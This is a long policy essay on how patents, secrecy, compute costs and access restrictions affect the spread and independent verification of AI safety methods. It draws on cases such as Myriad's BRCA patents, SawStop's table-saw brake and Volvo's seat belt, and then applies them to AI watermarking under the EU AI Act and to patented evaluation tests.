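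Secrecy probably limits the spread of safety methods more than patents do. No frontier developer appears to have sued another over a patent, and the best-known alignment methods seem to be unpatented. But when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Other developers could read the results of OpenAI's safety work but couldn't reproduce the training. The comparison is uncertain, though, because a company that quietly avoids a patented method leaves as little evidence as one that never learns of a secret method.

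The cost of computing can also matter more than a licence fee. In early 2025 Anthropic published a way of blocking dangerous answers with classifiers trained on written rules. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. A developer that spent $50 million a year running its models would have paid almost $12 million extra to use the classifiers, about four times the $3 million licence fee in the earlier example.

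In January 2026 Anthropic reported a version that added only about 1% to the cost, or $0.5 million a year for the same developer. It first checks the model's activations, which takes little compute, and sends only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more. But a company that pays to use another developer's model through a public interface usually can't see the activations, so it can't use this version without the provider's help.

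The main obstacle to the spread of a safety method depends on its type. For alignment training, it's usually secrecy or the cost of training a large model. Evaluation methods are easier to copy, but outside testers often lack access to the models they want to test. Patents could matter most for monitoring tools, which a start-up can build from published papers without training a frontier model.

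## Patented tests and independent evaluators

A developer could patent a test for dangerous hacking skills, run it on its own new model and announce that the model passed. An outside evaluator would then need the developer's permission to repeat the test. The developer may not want a second result, and it could choose who checks its claim or refuse everyone.

Patents have already limited independent testing in medicine. For about 15 years, one American company controlled testing for the best-known inherited causes of breast cancer, and patients who doubted a result could not get a second test elsewhere.

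### Myriad's monopoly

Harmful mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and some women who carry them have their breasts or ovaries removed. Myriad Genetics filed for its first patents on the two genes in 1994 and 1996 and began threatening to enforce its patents in 1998, according to *Commercial Opportunities and Ethical Pitfalls in Personalized Medicine*. One patent claimed any method of detecting an inherited variant in BRCA1. Other claims covered fragments of the genes only 15 base pairs (DNA "letters") long. A rival laboratory had almost no way to design a test that avoided these claims.

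*After Myriad* (Cook-Deegan and Niehaus, 2014) reports that nine laboratories stopped offering BRCA tests in the US. The University of Pennsylvania agreed to test only its own patients. By the end of 2013, Myriad had performed more than a million tests and taken in over $2.8 billion. It never established the same monopoly in any other country.

Laboratories normally check one another by testing the same samples and comparing results, but they can't do this when only one laboratory is allowed to run the test. In 2006, critics pointed out in a medical journal and in testimony before Congress that Myriad's test missed some large rearrangements of the genes. Myriad was already working on a fix, but the criticism may have sped it up, according to *Gene Patents and Licensing Practices and Their Impact on Patient Access* (2010), a report by SACGHS, a committee that advised the US health secretary.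 One woman who later sued Myriad had wanted a second opinion but had to make major medical decisions based only on the company's result.

### What other laboratories gave up

Mildred Cho and her coauthors studied how often patents kept laboratories from testing. Between July and September 2001, they contacted the directors of 211 American genetics laboratories and interviewed 132 of them by telephone. They excluded ten whose laboratories didn't do DNA tests. Of the remaining 122, 25% had stopped offering a clinical test because of a patent or licence, and 53% had decided not to develop one. The patents had kept them from performing 12 different tests. Cho's team found 22 patents relevant to those tests, and universities or research institutes held 15 of them.

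More than twice as many directors had decided against developing a test as had withdrawn one. A count of lawsuits or warning letters would miss most of those decisions. But the directors had a commercial interest in their answers, and those who resented patents may have been more willing to take part. The survey also couldn't show how many patients went without a test, because patients may have got it from another laboratory. Most directors thought patents had no effect on the quality of testing.

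Patents had a similar effect on tests for haemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron. *Diagnostic testing fails the test* (Merz, Kriss and colleagues, 2002) found that about 30% of the laboratories studied had dropped the test or never offered it. A later owner of the patents licensed them widely, and by 2007 the controversy had mostly died down. Patients with long QT syndrome, an inherited heart condition that can kill, fared worse. Two companies in succession enforced patents on the test before either was selling it, so for 18 months no certified clinical laboratory offered it.

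Patents caused less trouble in Europe, but the problem grew. In *Continental drift?*, a survey of European laboratories, 15% said in 2017 that they had refrained from performing a test because of a patent, up from 7% in 2008. Among non-profit laboratories, the share rose from 4% to 14%.

These surveys are consistent with Sampat and Williams's finding that gene patents had little effect on later research. A patent owner that ignores a scientist studying a gene may still assert the patent against a laboratory that sells tests for it. An AI evaluator that publishes scores or charges for its work is more like the laboratory.

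### A proposed exemption and its critics

SACGHS commissioned case studies of testing for ten clinical conditions and found no case where a patent-protected test was the first to reach the market. Patients suffered mainly when one company was the sole provider. They couldn't get a second opinion, and poorer patients couldn't get tested at all if the company refused their insurance. The committee found no consistent effect on prices. Myriad's test cost about as much per unit as tests for inherited colon cancer, whose patents were widely licensed.

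SACGHS voted 12 to one, with one abstention, to recommend a law that would let anyone offer a genetic test for patient care, or use patented genes in research, without infringing a patent. It rejected a narrower proposal to exempt only second opinions, because a laboratory would have little reason to develop and maintain a test that it could use only to check another laboratory's results. An AI evaluator would likewise have little reason to develop and maintain a patented test if it could run the test only after a developer had published a score.

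Three committee members dissented. They argued that patients' access also depended on what insurers covered, the limits hospitals placed on doctors, and where specialists worked. They said that developing a test could cost tens of millions of dollars and that weaker patents might leave many discoveries undeveloped. They saw no credible evidence that tests from sole providers were worse, and wanted regulators to oversee quality. IPWatchdog's *HHS Assault on Gene Patents and Diagnostic Methods* (2009) had already called the committee's view of incentives "shocking and surprisingly unfounded". Law professor Christopher Holman questioned the scale of the problem. According to *Our Shared Code*, he said that studies estimating that patents covered 20% to 41% of the human genome had counted patents that merely mentioned a gene.

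The dissenters' argument about investment is serious for tests that need expensive clinical trials. Their argument about quality is weaker, because a sole provider's mistakes are much less likely to be found without a second laboratory. Better insurance wouldn't solve that, since no other laboratory is allowed to sell a second opinion.

### What happened after the patents fell

In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Public Patent Foundation sued Myriad on behalf of 20 plaintiffs, including patients, doctors and laboratory directors. On 13 June 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics, Inc* that isolating a natural piece of DNA doesn't make it patentable, but that a synthetic form called cDNA can be patented. The Federal Circuit had already struck down Myriad's broad claims on methods of comparing genes.

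The Court announced its decision just after 10:30 a.m., and by noon two companies were offering BRCA tests. Myriad sued its new competitors over patent claims the Court hadn't considered, but by February 2015 those cases had ended in dismissals or settlements. By May 2022, 24 companies offered a total of 120 tests for the BRCA genes alone, and 43 companies offered panels that test many genes at once for inherited breast and related cancers.

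The ruling did not cause all of this. Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sorry you asked?* that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell 10,000-fold between 2006 and 2015, and that insurers changed how they paid for tests. One laboratory's medical director told them that it would have tested many genes together regardless of what the courts did. But the patents do seem to explain why companies waited until that morning to announce BRCA tests.

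Patent supporters cite a study by Sasha Hoyt, who estimated that a 2012 Supreme Court ruling against a patent on adjusting drug doses led venture capitalists to invest $9.3 billion less in diagnostics over four years. Cook-Deegan and colleagues object that she didn't account for other changes in those years, including the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos.

The ruling didn't affect Myriad's other advantage, its data on rare variants. Myriad had stopped sharing most of this data in 2004, so a rival could read a patient's genes but might not know whether an unusual variant was dangerous. Other laboratories responded by pooling their own data in BRCA Exchange, which grew from 11,923 variants in October 2016 to 72,467 in March 2024. An AI evaluator could face the same problem if it had the right to run a test but didn't have the developer's secret questions or grading data.

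### Who performs a patented AI test

AI evaluators usually have more room to design around a patent than BRCA laboratories had. A laboratory has to read the BRCA1 gene to test it, but an evaluator can often use a different test to look for the same fault in a model. However, a different test can't confirm the developer's own score.

If the evaluator does need the patented test, its legal risk depends on who carries out each step. The table shows who would perform each of the three steps in claim 1 of the red-teaming application published in July 2023, assuming the patent office grants the claim unchanged.

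| Arrangement | Writes the inputs | Runs the target model | Identifies failures | Who could be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator uses the developer's interface | Evaluator | Developer | Evaluator | Unclear, because they divide the steps |
| Evaluator downloads an open model | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Developer runs the evaluator's software | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, and perhaps the evaluator for encouraging it |

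In the first arrangement, neither party performs the whole method, but one can still be liable for the other's steps if it directs or controls them, for instance through a contract, or if the two act as a joint enterprise. The Federal Circuit applied this rule when it reconsidered the Limelight case in 2015, and held Limelight responsible for the steps its customers performed. A patent owner could argue that the evaluator pays the developer to run the model and decides when it runs. The evaluator could reply that it has no control over the developer's servers and must accept the developer's terms. No court appears to have settled this for AI testing.

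A patent applicant can avoid the problem by claiming the steps of *sending* inputs to a model and *receiving* its outputs. The evaluator performs both steps itself, even when it uses the model through an interface.

Infringement also depends on where the steps of a test take place. In 2005, in a case about BlackBerry email, the Federal Circuit held that someone uses a patented method in the United States only if every step takes place there. So an evaluator who writes the inputs and marks the outputs in London probably doesn't infringe a US method claim by testing a model on American servers. A British patent on the same method would raise a separate question.

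A developer can stop an evaluator from testing its model through the developer's own interface by closing the evaluator's account, so it doesn't need a patent on the test to do that. The patent gives it more power once it has released a model for anyone to download. The developer could also use the patent to keep an evaluator from running the test on competitors' models and publishing a comparison.

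### Research exemptions

American patent law has no general exemption for non-profits. The leading case is *Madey v. Duke University* (2002). John Madey, a physicist, owned patents on equipment in the laser laboratory he had run at Duke. He left after falling out with the university, and sued when Duke kept using the equipment. Duke argued that it was only doing research.

The Federal Circuit said that the exemption for experiments covers only amusement, idle curiosity and "strictly philosophical" inquiry. Even if an organisation makes no profit, the exemption doesn't cover work that furthers its legitimate business, which for Duke included research and teaching. By the same reasoning, a charity whose business is testing AI models would infringe if it performed every step of a patented test. Congress has exempted some work done to get drugs and medical devices approved, but has passed nothing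 similar for AI.

A court might not award much in damages against such a charity. A 5% royalty on $200,000 of testing work, for example, would be only $10,000. A patent owner that doesn't sell tests would also have trouble getting an injunction, since it loses no customers to the charity. But the charity could easily spend hundreds of thousands of dollars defending itself, so it might abandon the test as soon as it received a letter alleging infringement.

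British and German law allow more research. Both exempt acts done for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the invention, and a researcher with a commercial aim can still qualify. In the 1990s Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed companies to run clinical trials of patented drugs to learn more about their effects and find new uses.

This exemption covers research on an invention itself, but generally not research that uses the invention as a tool. An evaluator has a good case for the exemption if it runs a patented red-teaming method to learn whether the method misses attacks written in Welsh. It probably needs permission if it runs the method to find out whether a new model is safe to release.

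Evaluators who certify models may find it particularly hard to claim a patent exemption for experiments in Britain. In *Monsanto v Stauffer* (1985), a weedkiller case, the Court of Appeal accepted that trials to discover something unknown could be experiments, but not trials that merely showed a customer or regulator that the product worked. Belgian law is more favourable to evaluators because it exempts scientific work done "on and/or with" a patented invention, although an evaluator might still have to show that a routine safety test counts as scientific.

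### Government institutes

Public institutes can use a patented test without permission, but their governments may have to pay for it. Under a US law known as section 1498, a patent owner can't get an injunction against the federal government and can only sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. This should protect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

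In Britain, the Patents Act lets a government department use an invention "for the services of the Crown" in return for payment. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it can probably rely on this rule, although no court seems to have applied it to AI testing.

Both laws can extend to contractors. If CAISI hires a non-profit to run a patented test and consents to its using the patent, the owner must seek compensation from the government. The non-profit does not have that protection when it runs the same test for a foundation. A British contractor needs written authorisation, and the Court of Appeal took a narrow view of what counts as authorisation in a 2021 dispute between the patent firm IPCom and Vodafone. The contractor should therefore ask for express written permission to use the patent.

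Government-use rights don't protect others who copy an institute's methods. If a test that people run with the UK institute's Inspect software infringed a patent, the patent owner couldn't stop the institute from running it but could sue a company that ran it.

### What evaluators say gets in their way

No AI evaluator appears to have said publicly that a patent kept it from running a test. This is only weak evidence that patents do no harm, because most of the laboratories' decisions became known only when researchers asked about them, and nobody seems to have surveyed AI evaluators in the same way.

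Evaluators complain much more about terms of service than about patents. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues explain that AI companies forbid many kinds of misuse that a red-teamer has to imitate, so a researcher who tests a model's safeguards may lose her account or face a lawsuit. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Some companies run special access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues worry that a company can favour those who share its views.

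US copyright law also forbids breaking digital locks, and researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to study AI models. In October 2024 the Office recommended against it. It found that most of the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over accounts and platforms, so an exemption wouldn't have removed them.

Even an evaluator with a secure account may not have enough access to audit a model thoroughly. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss faults they could find by examining the model's internal workings or its training data. A patent licence for a better test wouldn't give them that access.

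Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information about the model. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. A patent owner could demand the same right of approval in exchange for a licence, but OpenAI obtained it through an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

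## Safety methods that a law or standard requires

An evaluator can often avoid a patented test by using a different one, but not if a law requires the patented test. The patent owner can then engage in what economists call hold-up, charging for what the user would lose by breaking the law as well as for its method's advantage over the alternatives.

### How a legal requirement raises the price

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer earns $50 million a year from an image generator and wants to mark the images so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Another company has patented a way of doing this. An unpatented method exists but costs $1 million a year more to run.

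| Rule | What the developer can do without a licence | Most it would pay for a licence, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Run the unpatented method | $1 million |
| Use the patented method | Leave the market | $50 million |
| Make 95% of images detectable | Spend another $3 million a year on improving the unpatented method | $4 million |
| Make 99% detectable, which only the patented method achieves | Leave the market | $50 million |

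If the two companies split the gain from a deal equally, a rule that names the patented method raises the fee from $0.5 million to $25 million, though the method is no better than before. A rule that names no method can have the same effect if only one method meets its standard (last row).

Hold-up also affects who supports a rule. With ten such developers, the most the owner could charge would rise from $10 million to $500 million a year. This gives the owner a strong reason to lobby for the strictest rule its method can meet, and the developers a strong reason to oppose any rule.

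Economists disagree about how common hold-up is. In 2015 Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine found that quality-adjusted prices had fallen faster for products that rely on patented technical standards, such as phones, than for comparable products. They wouldn't have expected this if hold-up were severe. But phone makers help write their own standards, and many own patents they can trade. A safety law also binds companies that didn't help write it and have no patents to trade.

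### SawStop's patents

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table. In 2017, American emergency departments treated about 26,500 injuries from touching the blade, including 2,800 amputations, according to *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposed rule from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Including injuries treated in clinics and doctors' offices, the total was about 49,000, which CPSC estimated cost society almost $4 billion. A voluntary standard has required better blade guards since 2010, but many users take them off, and injuries were as common in 2021 as in 2010.

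Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent attorney, invented a saw that stops when it touches skin. The saw sends a small electrical signal through the blade. When a finger changes the signal, a brake slams a block of aluminium into the blade, which drops below the table. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* notes that this tends to destroy the blade and the saw takes about 15 minutes to get working again. But Gass's company, SawStop, reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury.

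SawStop first tried to license the invention to the big manufacturers. In a later lawsuit, it said that Ryobi had agreed in 2002 to pay 3% of each saw's wholesale price, rising to 5% if most of the industry took licences. The deal fell through. According to a case summary by Midpage, SawStop alleged that Ryobi, Emerson, Black & Decker and others had agreed at a meeting to boycott the technology, and had then stalled or abandoned talks or made offers in bad faith. SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004.

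No court decided whether the boycott had happened. Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015) reports that an appeals court let SawStop pursue the boycott claim, but not a claim that the manufacturers had manipulated a safety standard. Three years later the same court ruled that SawStop had sued too late, according to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018).

Bosch had developed a rival saw, the REAXX, which used a small explosive charge to pull the blade below the table. CPSC tested both saws with a probe that simulated a finger. SawStop's saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 mm into the probe, and Bosch's cut 1.8 to 2.5 mm. The REAXX was cheaper to reset, because firing the charge did not ruin the blade and each $100 cartridge worked twice.

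In July 2015 SawStop filed a complaint against Bosch with the International Trade Commission (ITC), a US agency that can ban imports that infringe patents. The ITC has to consider public health before it bans a product, but it doesn't have to apply the test that has made injunctions harder to get in court. In January 2017 the ITC found that Bosch had infringed two of SawStop's patents and banned the REAXX. Bosch had to stop selling the saw on 27 March, according to Contractor Supply's *Bosch REAXX table saw update* (2017), but distributors could sell any they had already bought.

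The ban covered only unlicensed saws, so Bosch could have resumed sales with SawStop's permission. The two companies settled in August 2018 on secret terms, but Bosch later told CPSC that it had no plans to bring the saw back. American woodworkers therefore lost a saw that protected them about as well as SawStop's. Gass responded, as quoted by Pro Tool Reviews, that the technology would never have reached the market without patent protection. He may be right, since the large manufacturers had turned it down.

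### The proposed table-saw rule

Gass and others had asked CPSC in 2003 to require this kind of protection. CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. A new table saw would have to cut no more than 3.5 mm into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second, and manufacturers could choose how to meet this limit. CPSC expected net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, even though the price of the cheapest saws would more than double, to $400 or more.

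Many objectors said the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. CPSC replied that the rule would encourage new technology, and pointed to the Felder Group's system, which senses an approaching hand and uses magnets to drop the blade. But Felder offered it on only one saw, which cost more than $25,000. CPSC accepted that one supplier dominated the market. It proposed to give manufacturers 36 months to comply, instead of the usual legal maximum of 180 days, so that they could develop their own systems or negotiate licences. It had no power to license SawStop's patents or control the price of saws.

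CPSC left royalties out of its cost estimates because they only move money from one company to another. This is reasonable for each saw sold, but a high royalty would also discourage some people from buying a new saw. CPSC already expected sales to fall by 17% to 50% without counting royalties, and people who keep their old saws get no protection from the rule.

CPSC commissioner Peter Feldman wrote to SawStop and its German owner, TTS, on the day the commission voted to publish the revised proposal. Feldman (2023) said that Gass had obtained more than 100 patents on the technology by 2016, and that he knew of no commitment to license them on fair terms. In 2019 the head of TTS's North American business had told CPSC that the company wouldn't work out a licence structure until doing so no longer looked futile. If that meant waiting for a rule, TTS would have set its price when manufacturers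 were least able to refuse.

In February 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to give up one patent, US 9,724,840, on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. But manufacturers would have had to design and build their new saws before then, while the patent was still in force, and SawStop would have kept its other patents. At a CPSC hearing, Howard said he knew of no other SawStop patent that would stop other companies from developing this kind of technology, but he declined to commit to licensing the remaining patents.

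That May, SawStop sued Felder over three of those other patents. In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, Feldman and Dziak (2024) said the lawsuit showed that SawStop was a gatekeeper after all. SawStop had now taken legal action against both competitors CPSC had named.

CPSC dropped the proposed rule in August 2025, when Feldman was its acting chairman. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), published on 29 September, made this official. American law therefore still doesn't require saws to stop on contact with skin, and CPSC would have to start again with a new proposal to require it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*, consumer advocates warned that the decision, which also ended several other proposed rules, would lead to more amputations.

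In a later list of achievements, CPSC said it had prevented a monopoly by withdrawing a rule that would have required a single patented technology. The rule's text didn't require one, but in practice the rule might have, given how SawStop treated its competitors. The patents gave opponents of the rule one of their best arguments, but may not have decided the outcome. Many people who commented on the 2017 proposal objected to the cost or wanted to choose for themselves, and CPSC withdrew rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters at the same time.

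### Volvo's seat belt

People often contrast SawStop with Volvo, which is said to have given away the patent on the three-point seat belt. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* makes this claim, and so does Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile of the Volvo engineer who designed the belt.

Bohlin's patent covered a particular design of three-point belt, not three-point belts in general. Volvo applied for it in Sweden on 29 August 1958, more than 50 years after the first patent on a safety belt, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article from the German patent office (DPMA). The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says that examiners doubted Bohlin's belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed. Bohlin improved on it by joining the chest strap and the lap strap at a single point beside the hip, so that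 a driver could buckle up with one hand. Other carmakers could have fitted a different three-point belt without Volvo's permission, as long as nobody else's patent covered it.

It's also unclear what Volvo gave away. Berg (2022), in *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent*, calls the US patent, granted on 10 July 1962, an "open patent", which isn't a category in American law. Volvo could have dedicated the patent to the public, offered free licences or never sued anyone. Neither patent office's account mentions free use, and no formal dedication or licence seems to be publicly available. Still, there is no sign that Volvo ever charged a competitor.

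This generosity was valuable because the United States began requiring shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars in 1968, and Volvo's American patent, granted in 1962, lasted until 1979. Volvo could have tried to charge for about 11 years after the requirement began. Forgoing this money was easier for Volvo than it would have been for SawStop, because Volvo's business was selling cars, while SawStop's main advantage over other saw makers was its patented brake.

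Free use of the patent didn't get people to wear seat belts. In Germany, new cars had to have belts from 1974 and people had to wear them from 1976, but only about 60% wore them until the government introduced a fine in 1984. The share then rose above 90%.

### Ways to prevent hold-up

The simplest remedy is to make companies disclose their patents before a regulator or standards body chooses a method. In the 1990s, California's air regulator wrote rules for cleaner petrol using research from the oil company Unocal. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Unocal presented the research as free to use while it was seeking patents on the same fuels. Refiners rebuilt their plants to comply, and a jury then awarded Unocal 5.75 cents for each infringing gallon. Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents in 2005, when Chevron bought it. Disclosure would have let California choose a different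 formula or negotiate with Unocal before issuing the rules. It wouldn't have helped with SawStop, whose patents were already well known.

Many standards bodies also ask participants to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise doesn't fix a price, but a court can set one. Motorola promised such terms for patents on Wi-Fi and video compression, then asked Microsoft for royalties that Microsoft estimated at about $4 billion a year. In 2013 a judge in Seattle set the royalties at about $1.8 million a year. American courts try to exclude the hold-up part of the price, which is the value a patent gains merely because a standard includes it.

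Royalty-free policies go further. The World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the technical rules for web pages, requires companies that help write a standard to license, free of charge, the patents needed to follow it. A company can withhold a particular patent only if it says so early, normally within 150 days of the first public draft, so that the others can design the standard to avoid it. Neither kind of promise binds companies outside the standards body.

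A law can instead force the owner to grant a licence. Section 308 of the US Clean Air Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for one when:

- a company needs the patent to meet certain emissions limits;
- the patent isn't reasonably available;
- no reasonable alternative exists; and
- the lack of a licence could substantially reduce competition or lead to a monopoly.

The court sets reasonable terms for the license. No court seems to have ordered one, although the possibility may have encouraged some patent owners to negotiate. American consumer safety law has no equivalent, which is why the Consumer Product Safety Commission could do so little about SawStop's patents. A government's right to use patents for its own purposes wouldn't help either, because it doesn't cover companies that are only obeying a safety rule.

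Some European countries have a more general power to grant compulsory licences. In 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld a provisional one that kept an HIV drug on sale despite a competitor's patent, because some patients, including children and pregnant women, needed it.

The last remedy is to require a result without specifying the method, as the table-saw rule did. This works when several methods can achieve the result and no single owner controls them all. The regulator should therefore check who holds the patents before setting the numerical requirement.

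### Marking AI-generated content

Marking AI output is the clearest case of a safety method that AI law now requires. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment gives systems already on the market until 2 December. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is therefore €60 million, so the owner of a patent on a marking method that companies could not avoid using could charge a great deal.

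Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't name a method. The requirement takes account of costs and the state of the art, so a developer could argue that an extortionate licence fee counts as a cost. But the draft code of practice that the European Commission published in December 2025 said that no single technique was enough and called for several layers, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that its marking is adequate.

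The two layers carry different patent risks. For metadata, the leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A C2PA record travels with a file and lists how it was made and edited, and a digital signature reveals any tampering. C2PA develops its standard under a royalty-free patent policy, so its members can't charge for patents needed to follow the standard, but patent holders outside C2PA still can.

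California comes close to requiring the C2PA standard. From January 2027, large online platforms there must check for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The law doesn't mention C2PA, but no other specification fits that description as well.

Developers add a watermark because a screenshot removes the metadata. C2PA's standard lets a watermark point back to the lost record but leaves developers to choose which watermark to use. A patent on a particular watermark is therefore probably not essential to the standard, and the royalty-free promise wouldn't cover it. Several companies own watermarking patents, including Digimarc, which has been patenting digital watermarks since the 1990s.

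The text version of Google's watermark, SynthID, changes how a language model picks each word from the likely candidates. It enters the candidates in a knockout tournament, with scores that depend on a secret key, so the finished text contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce. Anyone with the key can check for this. Google described the method in *Nature* in October 2024 and reported that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally in a test on nearly 20 million responses.

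Google also released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the licence's patent permission doesn't cover a developer that writes its own version from the paper. Google doesn't appear to have published a list of the patents that cover SynthID, which makes the risk hard to judge. The image version is a greater concern, because Google hasn't released it in the same way and doesn't belong to SAIL.

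Hold-up over marking looks unlikely for now because researchers have published many ways of watermarking text and images, so developers have alternatives, as in the third row of the table at the start of this section. The risk would grow if regulators raised the robustness standard until only one company's watermark could meet it, or if they required every watermark to work with the same detector.

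### Required tests and audits

Laws on testing are even less specific. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, but the Act does not require any particular test. If the best test for some danger were patented, a developer that used a free but weaker one might still have to defend its choice under the "state of the art" requirement.

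The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards to support the AI Act. The first to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management, so it deals with a company's procedures and doesn't prescribe a safety test. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. It may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its method is sufficient. If a future standard included a patented test and proving compliance another way cost $2 million, a developer would pay up to about $2 million for a licence, which is much less than the cost of leaving the market.

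CEN and CENELEC ask participants to disclose relevant patents they know of. The owner can then offer free licences, offer FRAND licences or refuse to do either. If it refuses, the standard can't depend on its patent. The international bodies ISO and IEC have the same policy. Under this policy, a company in SawStop's position would probably have had to disclose its terms before a standard was in place, if it had taken part in developing the standard.

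American states mostly regulate what developers say about their own testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. Neither appears to name a particular test. A developer that names somebody else's patented test in its framework would have to keep using it, which could create a small hold-up problem. But California lets developers change their frameworks if they publish and explain the change, so a developer facing a steep fee could switch to another test.
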